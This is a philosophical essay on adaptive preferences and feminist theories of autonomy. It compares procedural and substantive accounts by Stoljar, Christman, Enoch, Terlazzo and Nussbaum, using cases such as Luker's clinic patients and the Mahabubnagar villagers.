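In the early 1970s the sociologist Kristin Luker studied women at a Californian abortion clinic who had had sex without contraception. Most of them knew about contraception and had used it before. Luker argued in *Taking Chances* (1975) that these women had weighed the pros and cons, though seldom explicitly, and were not ignorant or irrational. A woman who kept contraceptives ready had to admit that she expected to have sex, and she risked looking too available. A pregnancy might prove that she was fertile or push a hesitant partner towards marriage. Since any one occasion was unlikely to make her pregnant, taking the chance could seem reasonable.

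In her essay "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Stoljar accepts that the women reasoned in this way and asks why they counted these things as costs and benefits. Planning for sex is embarrassing only if decent women are not supposed to plan for it, and pregnancy raises a woman's standing only if her worth depends on bearing children. The music student judged her new career by standards that nobody had reason to distrust, but these women relied on norms that Stoljar regards as false and oppressive. Many feminists think that a preference based on such norms is not autonomous, which Stoljar calls the feminist intuition. She argues that purely procedural theories cannot explain it. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she points out that this claim is conditional. If we accept the intuition, we need a substantive theory of autonomy to account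 for it.

### How the women pass the procedural tests

Stoljar argues that women like those Luker studied could meet each of the conditions that procedural theorists have proposed.

One condition, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is that a person's second-order desires support the desire she acts on. He contrasts an addict who hates his craving with an addict who is glad of it. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he wants to have. In later work Frankfurt required that a person identify wholeheartedly with the desire that moves her. One of Luker's women might prefer to leave contraception to chance and also want to be the sort of woman who doesn't plan for sex. If she has no wish to be different, she meets Frankfurt's condition.

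Frankfurt's condition concerns only how a person's desires fit together at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard objection, that a hypnotist could implant the whole arrangement, including the wholehearted approval. John Christman therefore considers the desire's history. In his early version, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In his later version, the test is whether critical reflection on how the desire arose would leave her alienated from it, meaning that she would judge it negatively or react to it with a negative emotion. A victim of the hypnotist would probably recoil on finding out what had happened. But one of Luker's women may know that she learned about respectability from her mother and think her mother was right to teach her.

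The philosopher Paul Benson had already raised this difficulty for Christman with the example of an eighteen-year-old college student. She does well in her studies and has many friends, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", so she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She has learned to tie her worth to her appearance. Benson thinks she has learned this so thoroughly that she would not have resisted it even if she had paid attention to how she was learning it.

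Other conditions concern a person's abilities and her attitude to herself. Stoljar considers whether the women lack self-knowledge, whether their upbringing has inhibited their capacity to reflect, and whether they lack self-confidence. A woman can know that she cares about looking respectable without knowing that the norm of respectability is false, because its falsity isn't a fact about her own mind. Luker's account of the women's reasoning suggests that they could weigh things up properly. Some of them may have had little self-confidence, but a woman can also think well of herself because she lives up to the norm. The philosopher Diana Meyers would look for damage to skills such as introspection and imagination, and oppression probably damages these in some women. But the feminist intuition applies to any woman whose preference rests on the norm, even if her skills are excellent.

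Such a woman seems unable to see that the norm is mistaken. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a similar inability in JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and endorses his own cruelty. Wolf holds that JoJo is not free, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. Theories of this kind require normative competence, the ability to recognise and apply the right standards.

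In her 2014 chapter, Stoljar says she had earlier conflated this requirement with another, which limits what an autonomous person may prefer. A woman who fully understands the case against obeying her husband and still prefers to obey him could be normatively competent, but she would not be autonomous under a theory that rules out any preference for subservience.

Stoljar's 2000 view is a strong substantive theory of autonomy because it places a condition on content. Unlike Nussbaum, she does not need to show that taking contraceptive risks was bad for these women, because she argues that their reasons for taking them were not fully their own.

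### When endorsement is a sign of deeper oppression

Suppose parents teach their two daughters that a wife should obey her husband. One daughter only half believes it, so she obeys but resents it and is ashamed of herself. The other believes it completely, obeys gladly and is grateful to her parents. Only the resentful daughter fails Frankfurt's and Christman's tests of autonomy. A slightly more effective upbringing would have removed her resentment and she would have passed too, so women are more likely to pass these tests when their training has worked better.

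Thomas Hill described a wife who is like the contented sister. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and hardly forms any interests of her own. Andrea Westlund, who discusses the case, notes how little ambivalence the wife feels about her role. On Frankfurt's account, this lack of ambivalence is a mark of autonomy, but to many feminists it shows how little of her own point of view she has left.

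Adaptation makes the problem for Christman worse, as Stoljar explains in her chapter for Veltman and Piper. The fox ends his frustration by giving up his desire for the grapes, so he isn't alienated from the preference he adopts. A girl who turns away from careers that her family has closed to her is in the same position. If she feels alienated from anything, it will be from the ambition she gave up, so by Christman's test her preference for housework is the autonomous one.

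Enoch makes the related point that when oppressed people consent to their conditions, their consent sometimes indicates how deep the oppression goes. If endorsement always indicated oppression, nothing a contented wife said could count in favour of her autonomy, and an observer would have to judge a woman who had thought hard about her marriage the same way as one who never had. The observer therefore needs other evidence, such as what the woman's family taught her, what happened to women who refused, and whether she has ever known anyone who lived differently. If that evidence is worrying, her endorsement does little to remove the worry, but does not add to it.

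Women can also go on endorsing a norm after the conditions that led them to endorse it have changed. Stoljar cites a magazine report about a town in the United States where many men lost their jobs when a factory closed. In several families, wives who had not previously worked became the main earners, but both spouses still regarded the husband as head of the household. Elster treated reversibility as the sign of an adaptive preference, but these attitudes did not reverse when the women's circumstances changed. A few families in a magazine report are weak evidence, and some wives may have been tactful towards a husband who had lost his job. Still, the example gives some reason to think that oppression can shape a preference that persists after someone's options improve.

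### What explains an autonomy deficit

Pettigrew credits the term "autonomy deficit" to Stoljar, but Stoljar took it from Khader, who had used it to deny that adaptive preferences are autonomy deficits. Stoljar agrees with Khader that the definition of an adaptive preference should not mention autonomy, since adaptation is a psychological process. She treats whether an adaptive preference is also less than autonomous as a separate question. She concludes that many of the adaptive preferences that concern feminists are less than autonomous, but that some adaptive preferences are unobjectionable.

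Bruckner's example of a widow shows why the unconscious process cannot be the whole explanation. After a period of mourning, she gradually stops wanting to share experiences with her dead husband and begins to want to share them with someone new. Her preferences have adjusted to what is possible, though she neither decided on the change nor noticed it. Yet hardly anyone would deny that her new wish is her own.

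Stoljar offers two explanations of the deficit, both traced to Elster. One concerns how the person's preference was caused. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin held that reflection makes a desire autonomous only if the reflection is itself independent, meaning free from influences such as hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and coercive persuasion. Christman adds that people cannot reflect properly if they have been denied a minimal education or any exposure to alternatives. Stoljar follows the philosopher Ann Cudd in holding that indoctrination, manipulation and adaptation to unfair circumstances often lead oppressed people to want what oppresses them. If so, many of their preferences will fail the independence requirement, although one would have to examine each case to be sure.

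So procedural theorists can reach the conclusion that many feminists want. Stoljar thinks that they must give up moral neutrality to do so, because anyone applying the requirement must decide when persuasion is coercive, how much education is enough and which alternatives are adequate. Cudd argues that a purely empirical account of coercion cannot distinguish a forced choice from a merely hard one. This is a good objection to theorists who want to avoid moral judgements altogether, but it is less damaging to those who, like Enoch, morally judge the causes of a preference but not its content.

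Stoljar's other explanation concerns whether the person was free to do otherwise. She draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, including morally acceptable ones. Raz imagines a woman on a desert island hunted by a wild beast. She may be very good at making plans and decisions, but everything she does is aimed at not being eaten. Similarly, Stoljar thinks a girl is less autonomous if she comes to prefer household chores only because her family allows her nothing else.

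Khader objects that Raz would have to say that people who choose bullfighting are not autonomous, because bullfighting is too dangerous to be consistent with their flourishing. Stoljar replies that this misreads Raz, whose test concerns the range of options a person chose from. A bullfighter who could have had other decent careers therefore chooses autonomously, even if he chooses badly. Stoljar has accordingly moved away from strong substantive theories. She still thinks that explaining the feminist intuition requires a moral standard, but no longer thinks the standard must apply to the preference's content. She now judges a preference by the circumstances in which the person formed it, which puts her closer to Enoch than to the strong substantive theorists.

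Stoljar extends the argument to richer societies with an example from Cudd. Because women earn less than men on average, a couple with children may be better off if the mother stays at home. Each such choice is rational, but when many couples make it, employers and others come to expect women to put domestic work before a career, and women's pay and prospects suffer. Stoljar grants that this is deliberate planning and so not adaptive preference formation, but she thinks the women are less free to do otherwise than men are, and to that extent less autonomous. If she is right, reduced autonomy is very common, and it need not involve any change in what a woman prefers.

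### Women who bargain with patriarchy

Some feminists think that attributing deficits to women who make the best of a bad situation underestimates them. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say that seclusion restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty that veiling expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Because they cannot keep the benefits without the restrictions, they accept both as a bargain. On Narayan's account, a normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or someone literally coerces her.

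The philosopher Harriet Baber defends a wife who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless, which she judges to be worse. Baber argues that the wife doesn't prefer the violence, since she would take a better option if she had one. She thinks the fox in the fable of the sour grapes is similar, because he only pretends to himself that he doesn't want the grapes.

Stoljar agrees that these women are reasoning well. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, she answers that good reasoning shows competence, but that a competent person may still lack other things autonomy requires, such as adequate options. She also objects that Baber's fox, who would take the grapes given the chance, is deceived about what he really wants. Many theorists regard self-deception as incompatible with autonomy. Meyers, for instance, counts self-discovery among the skills of an autonomous person.

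The point about self-deception applies to the fox much better than to the wife. She may know that she would rather have a home without violence. If so, she has settled for second best, and her preferences have not adapted. Stoljar can still say that her *choice* is less than autonomous because all her options are bad, but that does not make her preferences unreliable. Her wish for a safe home is good evidence of what would be good for her, while her decision to stay mostly reflects what she can get.

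Khader also worries that calling such women nonautonomous might leave them open to coercion, since liberals usually appeal to autonomy to explain why the state may not coerce people. She imagines a government that refuses health care to poor women unless they stop giving their own food to male relatives. Stoljar replies that such a policy would be self-defeating because it would take away some of the autonomy the women still have. She compares them to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Even if indoctrination caused the Witnesses' belief, nobody would be entitled to force them to give it up, and a forced transfusion could be justified only as a last resort to prevent harm. Stoljar also argues that women with an autonomy deficit need not lack agency, since they may still plan, compare options and control themselves.

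### The procedural reply

Procedural theorists can accept that oppression often damages autonomy while denying that it always does. Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive partner because of religious or moral norms about marriage. Friedman grants that a person's reflections are a less reliable guide to what she really cares about under coercive conditions. But if the norms are among this woman's deepest commitments, her preference to stay meets the threshold for autonomy, although she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms.

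In his chapter for Veltman and Piper, Christman starts from four cases distilled from actual stories. After an accident leaves her disabled, Abby gives up her athletic ambitions and becomes a successful writer. Bernice has a similar accident, turns to alcohol and stays bitter. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, and her employers force her into prostitution to repay a debt. When she has paid it off, she stays, becomes a manager, and helps to traffic other women. Irina is also forced into prostitution, but she never stops hating it and planning her escape. Adapting seems to have restored Abby's control over her life but taken away Kaew's.

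Christman does not think the difference between Kaew and Abby is only that Kaew suffered an injustice and Abby an accident, because Irina suffers the same kind of injustice as Kaew and seems to keep some autonomy. He proposes that an autonomous person must be able to affirm, through what she does, the value of being the sort of person who does it. Irina can do this as a survivor, though not as a prostitute. Bernice cannot, because she finds nothing worthwhile in her present life. If Kaew sees herself as a resilient survivor who provides for her family, and she meets the other conditions of autonomy, Christman thinks we should not deny that she is autonomous.

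Christman uses the same reasoning against the philosopher Anita Superson, who doubts that a woman who veils partly to send men a message about modesty has enough belief in her own worth. He replies that this doubt concerns whether the woman has self-worth, and does not show that she would lack autonomy if she had it. He finds strong self-worth in the testimony of people who lived under far harsher constraints. One of them, Charity Bowery, was enslaved in North Carolina and tried to save enough money to buy her children's freedom while her owner sold them one after another.

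Bowery's testimony is strong evidence against the claim that oppression by itself destroys autonomy, but she and Irina both resisted. Hill's deferential wife is a harder case for Christman because she may affirm herself as an obedient wife. His best response is that a person often needs others, such as friends or aid workers, to help her work out how she understands her life, and that she should have a say in whether she is judged autonomous. Such conversations might bring out doubts she had never put into words. If they did not, Christman would have little reason to deny that she is autonomous.

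A more recent defence deals directly with deferential wives and willing slaves. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, proposes that we look for competence and reflection throughout the history and likely future of a choice, not only at the moment of choosing. Consider a woman who chooses a degree that leads to poorly paid work. She may endorse her choice wholeheartedly, but parents are more likely to expect a son than a daughter to go into science, and this may have affected her long before she applied. Looking at the past can reveal such influences without anyone having to call her choice bad.

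The approach also distinguishes between housewives who now behave the same way. One may have considered other lives and chosen deference, while another has never been in a position to consider any. Walsh allows that the first can be autonomous even though she has handed her decisions to someone else, and that a person can also authorise a way of life after she has begun it. The threshold for autonomy is the capacity to perceive options "where and when they exist" and to connect them to one's own life, values or goals.

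This threshold explains what may be wrong when an upbringing hides alternatives from a woman, but it is much easier to meet when she really has none. Raz's woman on the island, for example, sees every option she has and connects each to her goal of staying alive.

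## A captive who learns the piano, and preferences shaped by injustice

Raz's woman on the island has almost no options because a wild beast is hunting her, and a beast cannot wrong anybody. A girl whose family refuses to let her leave the house may have just as few options, but her family has treated her unjustly. Walsh's threshold does not depend on this difference, because it concerns how well a person perceives whatever options she has. Enoch's account does depend on it, since he proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who holds it has shaped it "in the appropriate way". In his sense, conditions are unjust to a person if they violate her rights or entitlements.

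Nobody wronged the fox in the fable, so his preference passes this test. Enoch then changes the story. The fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a fable. If the fox now comes to prefer going without grapes, his preference is less than fully autonomous, although his state of mind may be exactly the same in both versions. Enoch's reason is that someone who acts on a preference produced by injustice is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her life. He admits he has no analysis to replace these metaphors, but is willing to bet that a fuller theory of autonomy would support him.

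Like Cudd, Enoch doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral terms, and he is even more doubtful about manipulation. He adds that a good list of the causes that undermine autonomy would still not explain why it includes those causes and not others, whereas injustice gives a single reason for treating some causes differently.

### Why the captive's preference is his own

Many harmless preferences have an injustice somewhere in their history. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for many years in a room with little besides a piano. He comes to like playing, and still does after his release. He might never have touched a piano without the kidnapping, yet his preference seems as much his own as any other pianist's. According to Enoch, an injustice creates a deficit only if the process that shaped the preference was sensitive to the fact that the circumstances were unjust. Here, that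 fact played no part in his coming to like the piano.

Enoch does not claim that this makes the condition precise. A causal chain is deviant when a cause leads to its effect by a route that a theory was not meant to cover, and Enoch says that we often know such a chain when we see it. He thinks the chain does not look deviant when people form preferences under oppression.

Typically, the injustice must also be done to the person whose preference it is. The injustice counts even if other considerations justified the act that wronged her, because that justification does not make the resulting preference any more her own. Enoch thinks the preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it without the injustice.

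Autonomy is a matter of degree on this account. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that shaped it, and the more dominant that injustice was among its causes. A girl whose teachers occasionally joked about women engineers and a girl whose parents took her out of school at ten may both prefer housework to a career, but the second girl's preference is much less autonomous. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree also helps Enoch answer the objection that, on a demanding theory of justice, injustice has shaped nearly everything we want. He replies that many of our preferences may be less than fully autonomous, and that this is a worry about politics, not about his theory.

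Enoch treats injustice as one of several sources of a deficit in autonomy, along with false beliefs and the kind of inner conflict that Frankfurt described, and does not offer his criterion as an account of what autonomy is. He gives the example of a man who has come to want very little after long hardship. If the hardship was an injustice, his modest wants are not autonomous. If it was nobody's fault but he wishes he wanted more, they are not fully autonomous either. But if there was no injustice and he has no such wish, his preferences may have no deficit, however bad his situation is. The music student, whom nobody wronged either, is in a similar position, even if she adapted for the wrong kind of reason.

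### Making the preference one's own

A person cannot change her past, so a test based only on history would leave every preference that injustice had shaped with a permanent deficit. Enoch therefore allows that she can make such a preference her own by autonomously endorsing it later. He suggests that she may first have to understand how the injustice affected her. He agrees with other theorists that autonomy should not ordinarily require so much reflection, but thinks it reasonable to require more when a preference starts with a deficit. It also seems to him that injustice must not have produced the motives behind her endorsement.

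That last condition keeps the exception from undoing the rule. The contented sister of the last section already endorses her obedience, but her endorsement comes from the same upbringing as her obedience. It would count for more if she had lived for some years among couples who share their decisions and still preferred obedience. Even then, her upbringing would have influenced what she noticed about those couples and how she judged them. Enoch does not say how free of that influence she must be, and he admits that the idea needs much more detail.

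### What a deficit does to consent

Suppose the music student, now devoted to philosophy, tells a friend to take her instruments. Although her preference has adapted, the friend is not stealing them. But if someone had lied to her about her prospects as a musician, Enoch thinks her permission might not have the full force of consent, even if the friend did not know about the lie. He draws the general conclusion, which he calls dangerous, that the more injustice has shaped the preference behind a choice, the weaker the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering with the choice becomes, and it may disappear.

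Enoch argues for this by comparing interference with help. You often have a reason to help a friend with a project you think is a bad idea, because it is his project. You surely have less reason if he wants to do it only because other people have treated him unjustly. Since a deficit weakens the reason to help, it plausibly also weakens the reason not to interfere. But a deficit is never itself a reason to interfere. The person keeps her sovereignty, and Enoch points out that interference tends to have drawbacks and to succeed only partly at best.

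### Why not look at what the preference is for?

Enoch has three objections to judging autonomy by the content of a preference, as when someone says that a woman who prefers to go hungry so that her husband can overeat cannot be autonomous. One is that unjust means can produce good preferences. If captors condition a bully until he is kind, his kindness will pass a test of content, although it is less than fully his.

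Another objection is that a preference for almost anything could be autonomous in some setting. Enoch imagines a woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake out of a love with which she fully identifies, though no one expects it and no norm pushes her towards it. He thinks her situation is far from ideal but sees no failure of autonomy. Pettigrew makes the same point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman who always took the worst piece of the chicken and the seat in the draught, and who had no wishes of her own. Pettigrew suspects that if a man with a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society reached the same preferences by reflection, we would find him strange but almost laudable, and would not question his autonomy.

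Enoch also argues that our reactions depend on a preference's history. We are suspicious of the hungry woman's preference because she lives in a society that teaches women to put themselves last, and we would not be suspicious without that background.

A strong substantive theorist of autonomy could resist the second objection by insisting that someone who has given up every wish of her own does not govern herself, however she came to give them up. But Enoch needs to show only that the history makes some difference when the content stays the same, and his examples show that.

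They do not show that content never matters. Suppose the captive had instead come to prefer the locked room, and asked to go back after his release. The kidnapping, the room and the length of his captivity are the same as before, but the injustice no longer seems tangential. When we decide whether injustice shaped a preference "in the appropriate way", we seem to consider what the preference is for as well as how it came about.

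### Terlazzo's test of the options

*Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) had already proposed an "indirect substantive" account of autonomy, on which the options available to a person must meet a moral standard but the option she ends up preferring need not. The standard, given in Terlazzo's thesis *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, is that the person must have been aware of alternatives that were both live and valuable when she was forming her preference. A live alternative is, roughly, one she could seriously consider. A woman who thinks her husband should make all the family's decisions may therefore deserve full deference, provided she came to this view with other good ways of living open to her.

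The account is meant to respect people. In her criticism of Nussbaum, Terlazzo argues that a state can disrespect people without coercing them, by refusing to recognise their preferences as valuable when they conflict with its list of goods. An account that requires only the options to be valuable rules out no way of life in advance. Weimer (2017), in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, objects even to judging the value of the options.

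Enoch says he is following in Terlazzo's footsteps, but that the two proposals are not very close. She asks whether the person had good alternatives, while he asks whether injustice caused the preference, and either can be true without the other. In a remote village where the soil supports only one crop, a farmer's son may come to prefer farming although nobody has wronged him. If he never had a valuable alternative, his preference fails Terlazzo's test but not Enoch's. The student who gave up music because of a lie still had philosophy and law to choose from, so she seems to pass Terlazzo's test, but Enoch would find a deficit.

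Terlazzo's and Enoch's accounts also differ on a medical example from the Blog of the APA's *consent and the formation of preferences* (2026). You consent to risky surgery because your illness will otherwise stop you from doing a certain kind of work. Your parents and your society's films, schools and politicians have always taught you that only productive lives are valuable and that only this work is productive. The post suggests that your consent may not be completely effective. Terlazzo can explain this by pointing out that you have never been able to take any other view of a good life seriously. Enoch would have to show that teaching you this violated your rights, which is much harder than showing that it was false. In a note, he says that a false moral belief that comes from a mistaken book, and not from any injustice, need not undermine autonomy, though he is not sure that this answer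 is satisfactory. So his criterion probably misses some troubling preferences, which is acceptable for a partial account.

### The activist and the well-raised women

Pettigrew argues that the criterion also rules out autonomous preferences. He gives the example of a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. No one person could overcome the street attacks, police intimidation and insecure work he faces, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with the others, and it becomes part of what gives his life meaning. If he could now defeat homophobia alone, he would still rather do it with them. His preference is adaptive because he formed it when individual action could not succeed, and as a direct result of the oppression he faced, but Pettigrew would hesitate to call it nonautonomous.

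Enoch could answer that the activist has made the preference his own, since he knows how he came to it and approves. Pettigrew doesn't discuss this exception, and it fits the end of the story well. But it implies that the man's growing pleasure in the group's work was not fully his until he had thought the matter over, which is hard to believe. Enoch also can't easily call the oppression tangential. The activist joined the group because he saw that his treatment was unjust, so on a literal reading his preference is more sensitive to the injustice than that of the hungry woman, who may see no injustice.

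In the other example, a society believes that men have an innate wisdom and should grow up without criticism or restriction. Girls have plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones, partly because the women have come to value the restrictions of their childhood. The society treats women unjustly, because it regards them as less autonomous and less morally gifted than men. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's preferences lack any autonomy.

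This case is a weaker objection to Enoch's view. Being corrected for cruelty shaped the women's values, and such correction wrongs no child. The injustice lies in the adults' low opinion of girls and their neglect of the boys. If the boys had received the same upbringing for better reasons, the girls would presumably have turned out much the same, so the injustice does look tangential here.

Terlazzo's test gives plausible results in both cases, with some interpretation. The women lost nothing by not having the option of adopting the men's values, because those values were not worth having, and their freedom may have left them many decent ways to live. The activist already knew self-reliance as a valuable way of life and could still practise it in most matters. But if the relevant alternative is defeating homophobia by himself, that was never a live option for him, and the test would need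 a rule for how broadly to describe an alternative.

Whether the change was good for the activist is a separate question, and the answer may depend on when one asks. His younger self would have seen the change as a loss of independence, while his older self sees it as a gain. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another.

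Medical ethicists have since used a definition that suggests how to repair Enoch's criterion. *First among equals?* (2024) concerns preferences that are based on social injustice and may also perpetuate it. It examines the view that such preferences reflect only a patient's social context, not her true self, and that a doctor who refuses to act on them therefore does not violate her autonomy. The activist's preference does not meet the definition, because it came from an injustice but helps to end it. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* departs further from Enoch. It asks how a patient's outlook and her world have shaped each other, rather than evaluating her preferences in isolation. This may help a doctor understand a patient, but the doctor still has to decide whether to accept the patient's consent to a particular operation.

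Enoch could borrow the idea of perpetuating injustice and say that adaptation creates a deficit when it makes a person want less of what others wrongly denied her. The fox whose grapes Aesop took no longer wants them, and the hungry woman no longer wants her share of the food. But the pianist never stopped wanting his freedom, and the activist still wants to walk down the street without being attacked. This version explains the verdicts on all four, and on the captive who asks to return to his room. However, it requires comparing the content of the preference with the wrong, so it is no longer a test of history alone. It also fails to cover the bully whose captors made him kind, so Enoch would need a separate condition for preferences that other people implant directly. He can add one, since he never claimed to have found the only source of a deficit, but he would have to give up the simple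 claim that unjust origins are enough, whatever the preference is for.

### Is the criterion circular?

Someone who endorses all her own desires may be autonomous or very deeply oppressed, and Pettigrew thinks Enoch's criterion leaves a similar ambiguity about whole societies. He suggests that a society is oppressive partly because it leaves its members' preferences unsatisfied, or satisfies only those that are adaptive in the bad way. In a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward pursuing their own interests, the women might become somewhat altruistic and the men somewhat self-centred, both within reasonable limits, and everyone might be satisfied. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, which on Enoch's criterion depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew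 worries that there may be no fact about whether it is, rather than a fact we could never discover.

Enoch had noticed a narrower version of the problem. He says the injustice cannot be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, though it may be an earlier violation of the person's autonomy.

The charge works only if a society's justice depends partly on whether people's preferences are satisfied. On many theories of justice it does not, and Enoch himself defines unjust conditions by rights and entitlements. If the law lets only men become judges, it wrongs girls whether or not any girl wants to be a judge. To assess the caring society, we need to know why women do not take the other roles. If rules or penalties keep them out, we can identify the injustice without asking whether the women are content. If nothing keeps them out and the roles merely attract different people,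 it is unclear whether anyone has been wronged, and it seems right that it should also be unclear whether the women's preferences are adaptive.

A smaller circularity remains, because people can waive some of their entitlements. A husband who takes most of the food wrongs his wife unless she freely agrees to it, and on Enoch's account her agreement has less force if injustice shaped it. If the division of food is the only possible injustice, we cannot tell whether it is unjust without knowing how much force her agreement has, and vice versa. We can avoid this by looking at how other people treated her as a child, when she could not have agreed to learn that she deserved less. Terlazzo also gives childhood a special place, since she wants to respect adults' existing preferences, including adaptive ones, while preventing children from forming adaptive preferences.

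Looking back to childhood will not always bring agreement. Liberals and members of Mill's Mormon community may agree on every fact about a girl's upbringing but disagree about whether anyone wronged her, and so about whether her wish to become a third wife is fully her own. Enoch accepts this because he does not think a test of autonomy must be morally neutral.

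## Women without clean water and the list of basic capabilities

Liberals and Mormons who disagree about whether anyone wronged a girl can still agree that she needs clean water. A substantive definition starts from such needs, so it need not settle who wronged whom. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes meeting women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They had never lived any other way, and they did not think their conditions were unhealthy or that they were malnourished. After the programme, they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together that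 they were now cleaner.

She compares them with two other women. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women who depend on men have to put up with it. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She defended her body fiercely, but she did not complain about the wages or the housework, because she thought this was how things were and always would be.

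### Desires that a person never had

Elster's account covers only people who, like the fox with the grapes, wanted something before they turned against it. The women near Mahabubnagar had not given up an earlier desire for clean water. Nussbaum therefore prefers the approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who complains that people's satisfaction can hide their deprivation and includes people who have been used to deprivation all their lives. She thinks that most of the interesting cases involving women are of this kind, such as the girl whose family has taught her from infancy to expect less than her brothers.

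This makes it harder to say what the women preferred. The villagers had no complaint about their water, but nothing in the story suggests that they preferred it to clean water or would have refused a clean well. Nussbaum hesitates to say that Vasanti had a *preference* for putting up with abuse. Vasanti wanted the violence to end, so on Enoch's definition she seems to have settled for second best without adapting her preferences.

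Nussbaum calls Vasanti's adaptation the shallowest of the three. Vasanti lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights. Jayamma and the villagers first had to recognise that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right to a better one. So in these cases a woman often adapts her view of what other people owe her. If asked, the villagers might have told an official that they were content, even if they would have accepted a well. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a lack of complaint than against relying on what people would choose if offered more.

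### Ambitions that people can give up

Nussbaum also thinks that Elster's account covers too much. Besides the child who gives up his wish to fly, she mentions her own childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world and other children's wish to be basketball stars. Most people adjust such hopes to what they can do. As in the fable, they do so because they see what is out of reach, usually without any deliberate plan to change their characters. Nussbaum doubts that we should encourage anyone to persist in unrealistic ambitions.

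The cases that worried Elster include people under feudalism who did not hope for political equality or material comfort. If they adapted by the same process as the would-be opera singer, that process cannot explain why only their adaptation was a misfortune. Nussbaum explains the difference by what they stopped wanting, since people have a right to political equality but not to a leading part at the opera. Elster suggested measuring a person's freedom by how many things she wants and cannot have, but Nussbaum thinks we should measure it by how far she wants what human beings have a right to. By this measure, Vasanti, who hated the abuse, was a little freer than Jayamma, who accepted discrimination.

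Elster could reply that he was asking whether a want is the person's own, and that a want can fail to be her own even when adapting was good for her. That is fair, but Nussbaum is asking whether a want should guide public policy. What the person wants seems to matter more for that question. Her view gives no reason to discount the wants of the student who gave up music. The same is true of the gifted composer who gave up out of fear of bad reviews, because he wasted a talent but lost nothing that a government owes him.

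### The list, the threshold and the verdict

To say what governments owe people, Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; a relationship with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Bodily health includes adequate food, bodily integrity includes safety from violence at home, and affiliation includes protection from discrimination and humiliation. Control over one's environment includes being able to hold property and look for work on equal terms with men. Practical reason means being able to form an idea of a good life and plan for it.

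Each capability has a threshold, a minimum level that every citizen should be able to reach. Nussbaum leaves each society to decide exactly where to set it through political debate. To apply the test, an observer works out which capability is at stake and whether the person has a real opportunity to reach the threshold. If she does not, her acceptance of life below it is no reason to leave her there. Nussbaum states the rule in terms of the social choice function, a method for combining citizens' preferences into a collective decision. A habituated preference *not* to have something on the list does not count in this function, while "an equally habituated preference to have such things will count". The test is substantive because it distinguishes these preferences by their objects, even though habit may have produced both.

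The villagers fall below the threshold for bodily health, so their earlier lack of protest gave the government no reason to withhold water. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages likewise does not support a law that lets kiln owners pay women less. In Vasanti's case, the test discounts her belief that women have to put up with violence but not her wish for it to stop. She should have police who will act on a complaint and a way to earn a living if she leaves. The test by itself does not permit anyone to remove her from her home, because the goal is for her to be able to live in safety, and she decides whether to take that opportunity.

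Nussbaum applies her argument mainly to the choice of basic political principles, such as those a constitution guarantees, although she thinks the same defects make preferences a poor measure of quality of life. If someone has decent opportunities in two kinds of job, her preference for one over the other can still count in the ordinary way.

### Why better information is not enough

The villagers wrongly believed that they were not malnourished. Perhaps ignorance was the whole problem. If so, a government would not need a list, because it could tell people the facts and act on what they then want. This is the informed-desire approach. The economist Christopher Bliss, for example, defends relying on people's own preferences but allows an expert to correct people in a poor country who do not realise how ill they are.

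Nussbaum argues that writers who develop this approach have to add values of their own. The economist John Harsanyi relied on a person's "true" preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. A woman who is terrified of her husband does not seem to be in that state. But if rational choice requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, the theory's standards no longer come only from what people actually want. Harsanyi also excluded sadistic and malicious preferences, because he thought of everyone as a member of one moral community.

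The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his account. In his "cognitive psychotherapy", a person reflects repeatedly on the available facts, without evaluative language or pressure from anyone with prestige, and her rational desires are those that survive. Brandt expected an aversion to marrying someone of another race or religion to disappear, because it is passed on by culture and experience of such marriages would not produce it. Nussbaum replies that an untaught child might also lack hatred of cruelty or love of free speech. If reflection removes whatever people learn only from their culture, it will remove those attitudes too.

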